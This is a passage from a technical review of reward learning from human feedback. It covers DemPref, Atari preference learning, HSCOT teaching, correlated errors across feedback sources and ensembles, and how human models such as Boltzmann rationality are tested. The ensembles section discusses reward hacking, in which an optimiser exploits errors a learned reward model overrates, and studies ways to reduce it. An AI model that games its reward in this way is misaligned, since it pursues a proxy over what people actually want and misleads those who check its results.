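Demonstrations and comparisons complement each other. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes demonstrations as informative but imprecise. A comparison of two options provides at most one bit of information, but the robot can choose the options to reduce a particular uncertainty.

DemPref calculates a posterior from demonstrations and then chooses questions to narrow it down. It avoids questions that people can't answer. If a passenger's preferred merging speed could be anything from 20 to 30 mph, asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but few people could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first gives the robot the most information, since it can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.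 The robot stops asking when the expected benefit of another answer is less than the burden on the person.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) reported that an earlier version of DemPref learned much more efficiently in simulations than a standard method that used only comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues added two user studies with a robot arm, and compared DemPref with methods that used only one source of feedback or used the sources in a different order. They report that DemPref learned more efficiently than the alternatives and that people preferred it.

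DemPref can use any human model for the demonstrations, but Bıyık and colleagues present it with the Boltzmann formula, with a separate β for demonstrations. This formula cannot represent every difference between what people demonstrate and what they want. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If a woman always drives faster than she would like to be driven, no value of β will make her driving evidence for the slower speed. Comparisons may correct the error, but only if they outweigh the demonstrations.

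#### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained a program on nine video games without showing it the score, which they treated as the true reward and used to measure success. The program first imitated an expert's games. A neural network then learned a reward function from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and the program practised to increase that reward. In most runs a simulated annotator made the comparisons using the true score, and in some runs people made them.

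The results section says that the combination beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, although the abstract counts only seven games. The benefit of adding demonstrations to comparisons varied more:

- In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress from comparisons alone.
- In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them.
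- In Hero, demonstrations also helped a great deal, and without them extra comparisons made no difference.
- In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, demonstrations did harm.
- In the other games, they made no significant difference, except possibly in Seaquest.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In the basic version, the reward network learned only from comparisons. The demonstrations helped the program reach parts of the game it would not have found by itself, which gave the annotator more useful clips to compare. The time saved therefore does not show that combining two kinds of evidence produced a more accurate reward function.

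Another version did use demonstrations as evidence about the reward by automatically labelling clips of the expert as better than clips of the program's early attempts. In Private Eye, learning from comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also had these labels.

### Several feedback types in several environments

Larian and colleagues compared four feedback types in a single environment. They also tested whether a teacher who knows the true reward can convey it better by choosing the environments as well as the feedback. Feedback in a single environment may not reveal every part of the reward. If the shortest route through a kitchen is always dry, for example, no feedback given there will show how much the owner minds a robot crossing a wet floor.

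Their method, HSCOT, lists every constraint on the reward function that feedback could reveal in any of the training environments. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints until all are covered, then picks individual pieces of feedback the same way. For comparison, a second teacher picked feedback at random from all the training environments, using the same number of queries.

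The tests used 50 layouts of a plain grid and 50 of a grid with lava. Larian and colleagues set aside 10 layouts of each kind to measure regret. With HSCOT, regret on those layouts was zero in the plain grids and close to zero in the lava grids, whichever type of feedback the teacher used. Regret was higher with random teaching. The table shows the average number of layouts each teacher used.

| Feedback type | Plain grids: HSCOT | Plain grids: random | Lava grids: HSCOT | Lava grids: random |
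|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stopping the robot | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random teaching used slightly more layouts but revealed only a small fraction of the possible constraints, while HSCOT revealed all of them. HSCOT's advantage therefore came from which layouts and queries the teacher chose.

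Larian and colleagues also paired demonstrations with each of the other types, and HSCOT again reached near-zero regret. This is little evidence about the value of mixing feedback, because demonstrations alone had already done about as well. Mixing had the most room to help when the teacher could only stop the robot, since average regret across all 50 lava layouts was 0.188 with that type of feedback and zero with each of the others.

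The best type of feedback also depended on how the teacher picked queries. In the lava grids, stopping the robot at random worked better than random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, which was the most important thing to learn about, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The simulated teacher made no mistakes and followed the same human model for all four types of feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

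### When two pieces of feedback share an error

Combined feedback is most convincing when its errors are independent. Bıyık and colleagues assume that, for a given reward function, a person's demonstrations do not influence one another. That assumption fails if someone repeats a mistake because she thinks the robot expects it.

Suppose a demonstration and a comparison each point to the right one of two equally likely reward functions 80% of the time, and this time they agree. An observer who treats them as independent multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 for each and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Suppose instead that half the time the comparison simply repeats whatever the demonstration showed, right or wrong. Then:

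- chance that both are right: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72
- chance that both are wrong: 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

The correct odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The observer expects to be wrong 6% of the time but will be wrong 14%. If the right choice is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a safe alternative 0.9, the observer will gamble when it should take the safe alternative.

Lowering β for each feedback type doesn't fully solve the problem. To get odds of 6 to 1 by multiplying two equal signals, each must count for √6, or about 2.4 to 1. But a demonstration without a comparison should still count for 4 to 1, so the observer has to model what the two signals have in common.

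### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

The same arithmetic limits ensembles of neural reward networks. When a program optimises a learned reward, it tends to find behaviour that the network overrates. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. An ensemble can help if its members overrate different things, because their average or lowest score will then be less misleading.

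Ensembles have had mixed results. Ibarz and colleagues found that using disagreement within an ensemble to choose clips was no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed training. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), later studies of language models by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, especially if the members differ before engineers fine-tune them to predict rewards. But members with related training data, designs and preference labels can share errors, and a program that optimises the reward can exploit those errors.

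If n members have errors of the same size, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n × (variance of one member's error)

Averaging three members with independent errors reduces the variance by two thirds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.771. At that correlation, averaging three members reduces the variance by only 15%, and adding more members could never reduce it by more than 23%. The paper measured forecasts rather than rewards, and part of the correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen. But it gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models appear to share many mistakes.

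Measuring correlations between pairs may not be enough either. Suppose three judges each err half the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated. All three could still err together a quarter of the time, or never. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites work that makes the same point about groups of language models.

#### Weighting members by reliability

An observer can also give more weight to the members that have been right. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, do this for models that look at a partial solution to a problem and predict the chance that it will lead to the right answer. The weight of member m, which predicts a chance r_m, is:

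weight ∝ (probability of the observed successes according to m)^(1/τ₁) × exp(−r_m / τ₂)

The numbers τ₁ and τ₂ set the strength of the two adjustments. For example, suppose one member predicts a 90% chance of success, another predicts 60%, and 10 out of 16 attempts to finish the solution succeed. This result is 71 times as probable under the 60% prediction, so with τ₁ = 1 the second member gets nearly all the weight. A new problem has no attempts to count, so a small network learns to predict which members will be reliable. The training data often come from a stronger solver than the one in use, which makes the predictions too optimistic, so the last factor shifts weight towards lower predictions.

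On four sets of problems, this reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.209 with a single standard model to 0.173. When the program used the predictions to choose among 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Without the reliability weights, it was 55.9%. That difference is small, since results on a single problem set typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points between training runs.

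Qiao and colleagues can measure reliability because a program can check the answers to the problems, but there is no such check for how much a person wants something. An engineer could set aside some of the person's choices as a test and favour the networks that predict them best, but a network can predict choices well and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### Why agreement does not test the human model

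In the earlier biscuit and cake example, a woman with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.7 takes the biscuit 58% of the time if it is worth 1 to her and the cake is worth 2. An engineer trains many networks on random samples of her choices, using the right β but a discount factor of 0.99 for all of them. To fit her choices, the networks' estimates of the cake's value must be about 0.71.

The standard deviation of the networks' estimates falls from about 0.21 with 100 choices to 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimates converge on a value that is 1.29 too low.

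Now the engineer adds a network that assumes a discount factor of 0.7 and estimates that the cake is worth 2. Both kinds of network predict her past choices equally well, so the data cannot show which is right, but the robot can tell from the gap between their estimates that it does not yet know what she wants. It could then offer her both foods immediately, so that discounting does not affect her choice. She would take the cake 73% of the time if it is worth 2 to her and 43% of the time if it is worth 0.71.

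Another way to test a human model is to see whether it predicts what people do when the reward is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour in that case, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That claim is too strong, because Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann formula can be wrong and still identify the best policy. The paper proposes a model that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a person over a short episode. It reports better predictions of what people do, but leaves reward learning to future work. Ghosal and colleagues also warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational with a suitable β.

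### The comparison that is still missing

Nobody seems to have published a test of an ensemble of Boltzmann, exponential and hyperbolic models against each model alone, either with or without speech or facial expressions as feedback. The three models overlap, because the standard Boltzmann model, as Skalse and Abate define it, already includes exponential discounting. A useful ensemble would therefore combine different levels of noise with different kinds of discounting.

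The study that comes closest to testing a combined model is by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, on people walking to lunch. They inferred a joint posterior over noise and discounting, and compared their model with one that left out time inconsistency. But the walkers were invented, so there was no true reward to check the inferred one against.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, fit a different kind of ensemble. They give a language model many different profiles and weight the resulting simulated respondents so that their combined answers match a population's survey results. Over 14 American surveys, the average squared error on new questions was 0.014. Because the method is fitted to the population's answers, the test does not show what any individual wants. They also point out that more than one set of simulated respondents can reproduce the same results.

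Researchers could run the missing test with simulated people whose rewards they know. They would need to give each method the same data and the same candidate reward functions, and to fit β for each single model, since an ensemble could otherwise do better merely by allowing for more noise. Some of the simulated people should discount in a way that no model on the list describes. The researchers would also have to measure regret in new situations.
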